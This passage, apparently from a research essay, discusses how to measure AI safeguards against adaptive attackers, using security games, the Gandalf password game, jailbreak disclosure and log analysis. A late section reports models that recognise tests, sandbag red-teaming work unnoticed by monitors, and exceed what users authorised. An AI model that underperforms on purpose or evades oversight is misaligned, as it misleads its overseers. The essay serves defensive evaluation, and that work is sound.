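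Rahman and colleagues found a problem in a standard method for placing decoys on a computer network. The method assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will pick the one that is best for the defender. It also tends to create such ties, because the defender has no reason to protect a target further once the attacker has stopped preferring it. On a simulated network of 16 machines, the standard plan's predicted loss was 63.1 points, but the loss was about 80 against attackers who split their choices among the tied targets. When the same software flaws were scored differently, the gap was only half a point. Plans that allowed for quantal response did better in all 144 combinations of network, scoring, assumed weight and true weight. They did worse, by at most a quarter of a point, against some attackers who mostly or always picked the single best target. The simulated attackers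 each made one choice and did not learn.

Some methods also avoid estimating a weight. Pita, John and colleagues developed one in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012). It protects against an attacker's limited departures from a best response without modeling what causes them. Rahman and colleagues note that it can outperform quantal response when the weight is very inaccurate.

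None of this protects against a route the developer has left out. If attackers find a third route worth 6 that no reviewer is watching, the loss rises from 2.86 to 6. Once the developer knows about it, the best division of the same reviewers is about 61% on the first route, 3% on the second and 35% on the third, which lowers the loss to 3.87.

### Patrols in Los Angeles and Boston

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a Stackelberg model in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and later where to send dog patrols. The software, ARMOR, allows for several types of attacker with different aims. It calculates how often to cover each location, then draws the schedule at random.

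*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) assembled the evidence that ARMOR worked. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. That calculation assumes experts guessed the payoffs correctly. When the researchers quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the schedules barely changed, though they warn that other errors in the payoffs could change the schedules a great deal. In laboratory games, paid volunteers playing the attacker also did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against uniformly random ones.

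The evidence from the airport is weaker. Seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many the old schedule would have found. A larger budget had also allowed the airport to run several checkpoints a day instead of one. Measuring deterrence would require counting the attacks that people did not attempt because of the security. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would give a comparison, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

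The US Coast Guard adopted a similar system for patrols in the Port of Boston in April 2011. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) write that they believe it was the first real-world security system to use quantal response. They set the weight without data on real attackers. With the port's payoffs, simulated attackers chose targets almost at random when the weight was 0.5 and nearly always chose the best target when it was 4. The researchers chose 1.5 because it did best on average between those limits. In simulations, the resulting patrols did better across that range than patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The advantage grew when boat crews didn't follow the schedule exactly.

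An and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that the attacker's gain always equals the Coast Guard's loss. Under that assumption, designing for a perfectly rational attacker gives the same kind of worst-case guarantee as the 71% rule. The simulations therefore show how much the Coast Guard gives up for this guarantee if attackers make mistakes.

An and colleagues also had records of actual patrols. Before PROTECT, patrols were rare on one day of the week and peaked on another, and coverage of valuable targets was uneven. Afterwards the weekly pattern disappeared and valuable targets got steady coverage. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began reporting illicit activity, which they had no documented record of doing before, and An and colleagues count this as a sign of success. The reports are good evidence that patrols were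 noticing more, but they provide little evidence about deterrence, which should eventually reduce such activity. Crews had also received new guidance on how to patrol at the same time.

Game-based schedules are easier to evaluate against offenses that happen every day. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues tried them on a transit system where the threats included fare evasion as well as terrorism (*Security Games in the Field*, 2014).

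### From spam filters to changing models

Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues brought this kind of game into machine learning in 2004 with *Adversarial Classification*. In their model, a spammer makes the easiest changes that will get a message past an ordinary filter, and the filter's designer anticipates those changes and adjusts the filter. In their experiments, the adjusted filter did much better than an ordinary one. But they analyzed only one move by each side, and a spammer who learned of the adjustment would change the messages again.

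Later work assigned a cost to each change an attacker makes, often based on how far the altered input is from the original. Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes these cost functions as highly stylized. Different fields use different ones, mostly out of habit. A malware author, for example, cares whether the program still runs, which a count of altered features doesn't measure.

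*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that researchers should base the rules of the game on real attackers. The rules should state what attackers want, what they know, which inputs they can submit, who moves first and whether the game repeats. For instance, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. A detector that resists only invisible changes to the video won't stop them.

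The order of moves matters especially for testing. If attackers fix their method before the defender builds a model, the defender has the large advantage of being able to collect samples of the attack and train on them. A static test gives the developer this advantage because the attackers have already moved, whereas after release they move second.

Attackers can also use the same success repeatedly. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers an image classifier that is wrong 2% of the time. An attacker who submits ordinary images will find a mistake after 50 tries on average, and can then submit that image forever. Over $m$ tries against a classifier with error rate $r$, the share that succeed is about

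$$\frac{m - 1/r}{m},$$

which is 99.5% for 10,000 tries. To keep it down to 5%, the classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

Randomizing the answers doesn't solve this if the probabilities stay fixed, because the attacker can look for an input the model usually gets wrong and repeat it. Goodfellow therefore recommends models that keep changing after deployment. In the example, if each change made the attacker start again, the share would fall to 95% with a change every 1,000 tries and to 50% with a change every 100. The changes therefore have to be frequent relative to the time an attacker needs to find a new mistake. They also have to break the old attack, and a cosmetic update to a safeguard may leave a jailbreak working. Goodfellow presents this as a research direction and illustrates it only with a toy defense.

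### Attackers and ordinary users together

A model that refuses everybody is perfectly safe and useless. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, include ordinary users in the problem. Each safeguard $D$ produces one distribution of attackers' sessions and another of ordinary users' sessions, and the developer chooses the safeguard that maximizes

$$V(D) = (1-w)\,Q(D) + w\,R(D).$$

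$Q$ is the share of attackers who fail on every attempt in a session. $R$ is the share of ordinary sessions the safeguard doesn't interrupt, and $w$ is the weight the developer gives those users. Suppose one filter stops 95% of attackers and leaves 80% of ordinary sessions alone, while another stops 85% and leaves 97% alone. The stricter filter is better only if $w$ is below 0.37.

The data came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. For five weeks in late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned players to different models and tasks, and varied the order in which they faced three of the defenses. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Because players were responding to the defense they faced, the data are a small-scale version of the record that Kehrenberg and colleagues could not find, in which someone deploys a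 series of safeguards and observes what people do. However, the players were only trying to get a password and risked nothing.

Combining defenses helped a lot. When the researchers resubmitted players' final prompts to the three main defenses, only 14.5% were blocked by all three, so the defenses largely blocked different attacks. The players who reached a level that combined the three had already beaten each defense separately, but 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combined level, depending on the task. Defenses can also make a model less useful to ordinary users even when nothing is blocked. Models with strict instructions to protect the password gave shorter answers to harmless questions.

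The researchers also estimated that ending a session after three suspicious prompts would stop 75% of the attacks that got past every defense. They calculated this from recorded sessions in which players could keep trying. Players who knew that a third suspicious prompt would end the session might have been more careful or started a new session. The 75% is therefore a static estimate, even though the study was designed to capture how attackers adapt.

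### Games for language models in 2026

In the race to find flaws that *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* analyzes, the defender decides how much to spend before the attacker decides how hard to search. Let $m$ be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and $\mu$ the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in. Let $\theta$ be the value of a usable flaw to the attacker, multiplied by the attacker's search speed and divided by the cost of effort. Searching isn't worthwhile for the attacker if $m\mu \ge \theta$. Otherwise, the chance that the attacker gets in is

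$$1 - \sqrt{m\mu/\theta}.$$

If $\theta$ is 4 and both rates are 1 per week, the chance is 50%. Doubling either rate cuts it to 29%, and doubling both deters the attacker entirely. Faster repair also shortens any break-in.

Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. Suppose the defender loses 8 for each week of compromise and the repair rate stays at 1. If raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1 or less, the defender should raise it enough to deter the attacker. If it costs 1.5, the defender should raise the rate from 1 to about 1.8 and accept a 33% chance of a break-in. If it costs 2 or more, the defender should not raise the rate at all. These answers depend on the defender's guess about how much a flaw is worth to the attacker. If the true value is twice the guess, spending that should have deterred the attack leaves a 29% chance that it succeeds.

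*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) applies a Stackelberg game to open-weight models. The developer's commitment is real because it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The attacker wants to remove the model's refusals, and weighs the harmful answers gained against the resources the attack takes and any loss of capability. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the developer plans for the one that is worst for the developer. This avoids the optimistic assumption about ties that Rahman and colleagues criticize.

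*MAGIC* (2026) reverses the order of moves, so the defender sees the attacker's prompt before answering. A defender that always gave its best answer would be safe against any prompt, because it could always refuse. In practice, the developer has to train the model before the prompts arrive, and attackers can search for prompts it handles badly. The reversed game describes what training should achieve, but the Stackelberg game is closer to what happens after release.

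A defender might also mislead the attacker about where it is weakest. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the defender does this, and the attacker's gain disappears as the defender becomes more capable. The deception works as long as the attacker believes it, but an attacker who tries several methods and compares the results could discover it.

### Attackers who can choose another model

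Gilmer and colleagues warn that a game may miss something important if it leaves out an easier way for attackers to reach the same goal. For people seeking harmful help from an AI model, the easier way is often to use a different model, since some leading models are far easier to break than others.

We can add a rival's model to the earlier example of two routes, in which attackers' gains equal the harm they do. If attackers always choose the option worth most to them, the harm per attack equals the value of the developer's best route or the value of the rival's model, whichever is larger. The table shows what the developer achieves by moving from the even split to the 71% rule.

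| Value of rival's model to attackers | Harm, even split | Harm, 71% rule | Reduction in total harm | Reduction on developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 5 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The 71% rule prevents the most harm when there is no rival model. If a rival is worth 4 to attackers, the developer records harm falling from 5 to zero, but four-fifths of that harm has moved to the rival. If the rival is worth 6, attackers never used the developer's model, so the rule prevents no harm.

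Improvements at different companies can reinforce one another. Suppose the rival in the last row strengthens its safeguards until its model is worth only 3 to attackers. If the developer keeps the even split, harm falls from 6 to 5. If it also adopts the 71% rule, harm falls to 3. Adopting the rule therefore reduces harm by 2 once the rival has acted, but would not have reduced it before. No one can strengthen the safeguards of an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed, so its value to attackers limits how much all the other developers can reduce harm.

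Real attackers won't all move at once, but quantal response is an awkward way to predict how many will. Under the 71% rule, with a rival worth 4 and a weight of 0.5, the formula predicts that 47% of attackers will choose the rival if the developer's two routes count as separate options, and 64% if they count as one. The difference arises because the formula treats similar options as unrelated, a weakness Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a version that groups similar options, though someone still has to choose the groups.

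## Keeping the estimate valid after release

After testing a safeguard, a developer has to decide how much of the result to publish. Attackers can use published results to find the weakest model, and developers can use them to choose which attacks to train against. Both uses make the results a worse guide to what will happen next.

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranked SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 as the cheapest of four leading models to break. Anyone seeking harmful help could see which model to try first. But the ranking also gave SpaceXAI's customers a reason to ask for better safeguards. Without outside tests, those customers would have had to rely on the company's own claims about its safeguards. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

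Training a safeguard against a disclosed attack can produce a high success rate that applies to little beyond that attack. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, reportedly because of a narrow jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter trained against a technique that Amazon had reported. The Miami Herald puts the filter's success against that technique at more than 99%, but a static test of one attack gives little idea of how the filter will do against the next one. Even if it fails against other attacks, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's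 Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Tests that nobody can prepare for

Testers can keep their items private, as Gray Swan does, so that developers can't train on them in advance. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send every item there, and the developer could later find the items in its logs. Outsiders also can't check a private test's grading, so they wouldn't notice if a judge counted harmless answers as successful attacks.

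A developer can also hold some attacks back from training and use them only for testing. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, held-back attacks succeeded far more often than attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had used in training. This was partly because OpenAI had picked held-back attacks that had worked before. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer similarly doesn't train on the red team's attacks, apart from routine patching, so that the safeguards don't become specialized in stopping that team.

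Held-back attacks become a less reliable test the more a developer uses them to choose between versions of a safeguard. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 held-back attacks and releases the one that lets through the fewest. If every version really lets through 50% of attacks, and their scores vary independently by chance, the chosen version will appear to let through about 41% on average. The published figure will then be about nine points too low, even though the developer never trained on the attacks, because it used them to pick the version. For the published figure, the developer needs a second set of attacks that it uses only once, on the version it has already chosen.

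Fresh contests avoid this problem because nobody has seen the attacks before. Kahn reports that Gray Swan released new scenarios every week in its October 2026 contest. It also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. But contestants and their tools differ from year to year, so a change in the results may not reflect a change in the safeguards. An organizer can allow for this by entering an old model alongside the new ones. If contestants need five hours to break a model that took ten hours a year earlier, this year's contestants are about twice as fast, and a new model that takes them ten hours is better protected than the old one.

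### Reporting a jailbreak without spreading it

A tester can choose when to publish a test, but the person who finds a jailbreak may have no connection to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that such people have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. If they post a jailbreak online, attackers can use it before the developer has a fix. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs that reward people for finding jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But participants must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic's terms forbid them from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent.

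Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever programs they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt the practice that software companies settled on decades ago. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company, both keep quiet for a limited time while the company works on a fix, and then the finder may publish. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders could describe their work in general terms after the fix or the deadline. Finders could also tell governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. Developers would accept reports all year and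 publish their criteria for grading severity. They now grade reports privately and have a reason to play down jailbreaks that embarrass them.

In the longer run, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. A center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws in this way since 1988.

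The rule about telling other developers is important for measurement. If four models share a weakness and only one developer learns of it and fixes it, attackers can still use the other three models. That developer's numbers improve as attackers leave, even though most of them may have switched to one of those models.

The comparison with software is imperfect, though, because a patch usually closes a software flaw for good, whereas Timm and colleagues expected the idea behind a jailbreak to keep working after a developer had blocked a particular wording. The idea could therefore still work when the period of silence ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are wrong, leaving the prompts out of the published account still limits the damage, because someone who knows the general idea has to work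 out the details, which takes skill that many attackers lack.

Anthropic already runs one such program, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The program pays nothing, which may deter the people with the best jailbreaks. Anthropic has also published a draft framework for describing the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can discuss them in the same terms.

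The clearinghouse's statistics on how long developers take to fix jailbreaks would help with forecasting, because attackers can use a jailbreak only until it is fixed. The jailbreak counts would need more careful interpretation. A developer that welcomes reports will receive more of them than one that ignores them, and would look worse if only totals were compared.

### AI systems that recognize a test

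Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the AI system can tell it from real use. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to malware, which for decades has behaved harmlessly on researchers' test machines and attacked only on real computers. An AI agent could likewise recognize a test from its tools, its files or the way people word a task. The paper recommends running the same test in several setups and reporting the worst result, then repeating it at unpredictable times after release. The problem also affects tests in which one model attacks another, because an attacker that holds back makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed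 it.

### What the logs leave out

Logs from a released product record real use, so they avoid the problem of artificial tests. But developers mostly see the attacks they detected, so the count depends on both how many attacks there were and what share the developer noticed. If detections fall from 100 a week to 60 after a new filter goes live, there are at least three possible explanations.

| | Attacks | Share detected | Detections |
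|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| After, if some attackers gave up | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| After, if attackers hid better | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| After, if more attackers came and hid much better | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The developer sees 60 detections in every case and will be tempted to report a 40% improvement. Aonzo and colleagues describe how malware makers learned to imitate ordinary programs more convincingly as monitoring improved. A drop in detections right after a developer improves its monitoring is therefore especially hard to interpret.

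Incomplete detection also distorts the mix of techniques in the log. In the example with two techniques, suppose attackers facing the 95/20 filter use A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time, and monitoring catches 90% of the A attacks but only 30% of the B attacks. The log will then be 71% A and 29% B. Replaying the log against the filter gives an attack success rate of 26.7%, but the true rate is 46.25%. If the developer retrains on this log, it will put most of its effort into blocking A, which the filter already handles well.

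Red-teamers can estimate how many attacks a log is missing by sending their own through ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff catch 30 out of 100, then 60 detections of real attacks in a week suggest that about 200 took place. This works only if real attackers hide about as well as the red team does.

Alternatively, a developer can compare two detection methods, as biologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one method finds 60 attacks, another finds 50, and 30 attacks appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first one's attacks, so its 50 detections suggest about 100 attacks in total. Together the two methods found 80, so they missed about 20. This estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same attacks, as they probably do with the best-hidden ones.

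When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it can also search stored conversations for earlier uses to find out how much its monitoring missed. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to research and respond to jailbreaks, and says the policy has real drawbacks with customers. Even with this policy, a search would find nothing if the developer learned of a jailbreak two months after its last use.

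### Why a randomized rollout can mislead

Researchers who don't trust historical records often run a randomized experiment. A developer could apply a new filter to a random half of its traffic and compare the two halves. Randomization makes the halves similar at the start, but the comparison is valid only if the filter on one half doesn't affect attacks in the other.

Suppose each half has 50 successful attacks a week. One half gets the new filter, and the people behind 30 of its successful attacks move to the other half, perhaps by opening new accounts. The filtered half now has 20 successful attacks and the other half has 80. The comparison shows a 75% reduction, although the total is still 100.

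| Attackers' response | Filtered half | Unfiltered half | Reduction shown by the comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 move to the other half | 20 | 80 | 75% | 100 |
| 20 move and 10 give up | 20 | 70 | 71% | 90 |
| 30 give up | 20 | 50 | 60% | 70 |
| 30 give up in each half | 20 | 20 | 0% | 40 |

If $m$ successful attacks move from the filtered half to the other half and $s$ stop, the gap between the halves is $2m + s$, while the real reduction is $s$. Each attack that moves adds two to the gap because the filtered half loses one attack and the other half gains one.

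The last row has the opposite error. If attackers know about the filter but can't tell which half they are in, it may deter people in both halves. The comparison then shows no effect, even though the filter prevented more attacks than in any other row. Ayres and Levitt avoided this problem in their study of Lojack by comparing cities rather than comparing cars with and without the hidden transmitter.

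The experiment also can't show what will happen when everybody gets the filter, because there will be no unfiltered half to move to. The people who moved in the first row might give up. The total would then fall from 100 to 40, a good result, but this 60% reduction is smaller than the 75% in the comparison. If they found a new technique instead, the total would stay at 100. If they went to another company, the developer would record 40 even though the harm to the public was still 100.

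How the developer divides the traffic affects how easily people can move to the unfiltered half. If it randomizes each request separately, an attacker can resend a blocked request and will reach the unfiltered half in two tries on average. Randomizing by account forces the attacker to get a second account. Randomizing by region makes moving harder still, although people can disguise their location. But there are far fewer regions than accounts, so chance affects the result more. With four regions, there are only six ways to choose two for the filter, so even if the filter did nothing, the two regions with the largest falls in attacks would be the filtered ones one time in six.

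A developer can also turn the filter on and off for everyone in alternate periods. Attackers can wait for the filter to be turned off, so some of the attacks missing from one week turn up in the next. Longer periods make waiting less attractive and give attackers time to adapt, which the developer needs in order to measure the long-run effect. In the earlier model, where half of the remaining response happens each month, a developer that switched the filter every week would see little of that response.

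A developer can check whether attacks move to unfiltered traffic by applying the filter to different shares of traffic in different regions, which economists call a randomized saturation design. Suppose again that 30 out of every 50 successful attacks move when they meet the filter, and that each region starts with 100 successful attacks, or one for each percentage point of its traffic. The unfiltered traffic then has 1.07 successful attacks per percentage point when the filter covers 10% of traffic, 1.6 when it covers 50%, and 6.4 when it covers 90%. If no attacks moved, the rate would stay at 1 in every region. A rate that rises with the filter's coverage is good evidence of displacement within the product.

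A study design confined to one company cannot detect people who leave for another. To detect them, companies would have to count attacks in the same way and add up the totals. They could share these counts through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged among members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those companies to publish how much they use the agreement. Even a complete total would leave out open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

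For some kinds of misuse, it is better to count the harm itself. APACS added up British card losses across every type of fraud, which made it possible to see that fraud had moved from shops to phone and internet purchases. Similar totals for AI-assisted fraud would capture displaced fraud wherever it went, although it would be difficult to isolate the effect of one filter. Totals don't help with attacks that could kill thousands of people, because there are almost no events to count, and nobody should leave half the traffic unprotected to measure a filter's effect.

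### Testing again and again

Since no single measurement stays valid, a developer has to keep measuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have to stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including the ones that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence on how well they work, from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks.
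4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

The AI Security Institute also recommends that outside parties collect or check some of the evidence, and that developers publish their reasoning, with redactions if necessary. The first step discourages a developer from quietly changing which kind of attacker it considers after a disappointing result. The last step is the most relevant to attackers who adapt, because excellent results before release are not enough if the plan for retesting is poor.

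Clymer and colleagues propose three rules that make this more definite. The developer tests before release and doesn't deploy the model if the estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps testing for as long as the model is in use. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

They want the red team to work for months at a time and to use whatever a novice attacker could use, including social media, other AI models and black markets. If somebody posts a jailbreak online, the red team should learn of it as quickly as an attacker would. This partly solves the problem with logs, because the testers look for new techniques where attackers trade them instead of waiting for one to appear in the traffic.

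A permanent bounty program can keep testing the safeguards after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer pay for reported jailbreaks and also buy them on black markets whenever the price drops to what a novice could afford. The developer would learn the going price of a jailbreak from these purchases, which is close to a direct measure of evasion cost. That price could rise because the safeguards have improved or because more people want to break them.

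In the example, the developer adds every jailbreak it finds to its training data and updates the model and filters daily. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can try the whole list of harmful requests in an afternoon, before any patch arrives, but a real attacker needs the answers gradually over several months. To test the patching realistically, the developer also patches after every three requests that a red-teamer gets fulfilled, which is the most the experts think a novice could use in a day.

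A bounty that finds nothing is easy to overinterpret. Before Fable 5's release, testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). If jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate per hour of skilled work, this result implies with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. But if 500 equally skilled people each spent two hours a day on the model after release, they would put in 1,000 hours on the first day, and even three universal jailbreaks that day would be consistent with the test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make them slow and costly enough to detect before people could use them at scale.

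### How quickly a developer has to react

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month is an arbitrary choice, so they simulate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, somebody releases a universal jailbreak that lets everyone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The researchers run the simulation many times and use the uplift model to track expected harm. In their example, expected harm takes three months to cross the limit, because even with full help an attempt needs time to succeed. A developer that corrects the problem within one month would therefore do so well before expected harm crosses the limit.

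The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that a model whose safeguards have failed is as helpful as one that never had any, which is pessimistic and therefore safe to make. The second is that when the jailbreak appears, the chances of people partway through an attempt improve from then on at a rate that depends only on their current chance of success and on the model, not on how they got that far. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, or when.

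Lucas's objection applies to the third assumption. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who had not thought an attempt worthwhile. Suppose the expected harm rises at a constant rate after the jailbreak appears and reaches the limit in 13 weeks. If the extra attempts double that rate, the harm reaches the limit in 6.5 weeks.

The month allowed for a correction also begins only when the developer recognizes the problem. To stay below the limit, it needs

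$$\text{time to notice} + \text{time to correct} < \text{time until the risk reaches the limit}.$$

With 13 weeks available and four needed for the correction, the developer has nine weeks to notice a new jailbreak. If extra attempts cut the 13 weeks to six and a half, it has two and a half weeks. A company that tested its safeguards every three months could fail in either case, since a jailbreak that appeared just after one test could go unnoticed for 13 weeks. Testing every four weeks would be enough only in the first case. This is a strong argument for continuous testing, especially if people who find rare jailbreaks tend to keep them secret, as Gleave believes.

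Some harms happen too fast for the developer to notice a safeguard failure and correct it. If a universal jailbreak would let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, a response that takes a month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to do serious damage, and they leave such cases for future work. A cyberattack carried out by AI agents could be one such case. For these harms, the safeguards have to work from the first day, or the model has to stay out of general use.

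The suspension of Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how fast a company can act under pressure. Anthropic cut off access as soon as the government's order took effect, and it restored the model 19 days later with a new filter that the government had tested. However, Anthropic didn't have to find the technique itself, because Amazon had reported it. Few companies would shut down their best model so readily without an order.

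### What developers did in 2026

Several release decisions in 2026 depended on whether safeguards were good enough, though not always safeguards against misuse. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before it releases such a model.

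Later that month OpenAI decided not to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorized and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Both problems concerned the model's own conduct, so better filters against jailbreaks would not have solved them.

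In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had decided in November to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Johnson (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* and adds that the pause delayed some launches.

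A pause of this kind makes sense for fast harms, where there may be no time to correct a mistake after release. A more capable model is also worth more effort to break, so a filter that was good enough for its predecessor may not be good enough for it. But during the pause, Anthropic can test the improved filters only against red teams. Giving the model to selected organizations first, as it did with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, doesn't help much, because their logs record the behavior of vetted customers, who don't include the people most likely to attack a model.

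Johnson reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees have. If that access includes test results and logs, the evaluators could check held-back tests and detection rates without publishing anything an attacker could use. They would still be relying on the attacks Anthropic had detected.
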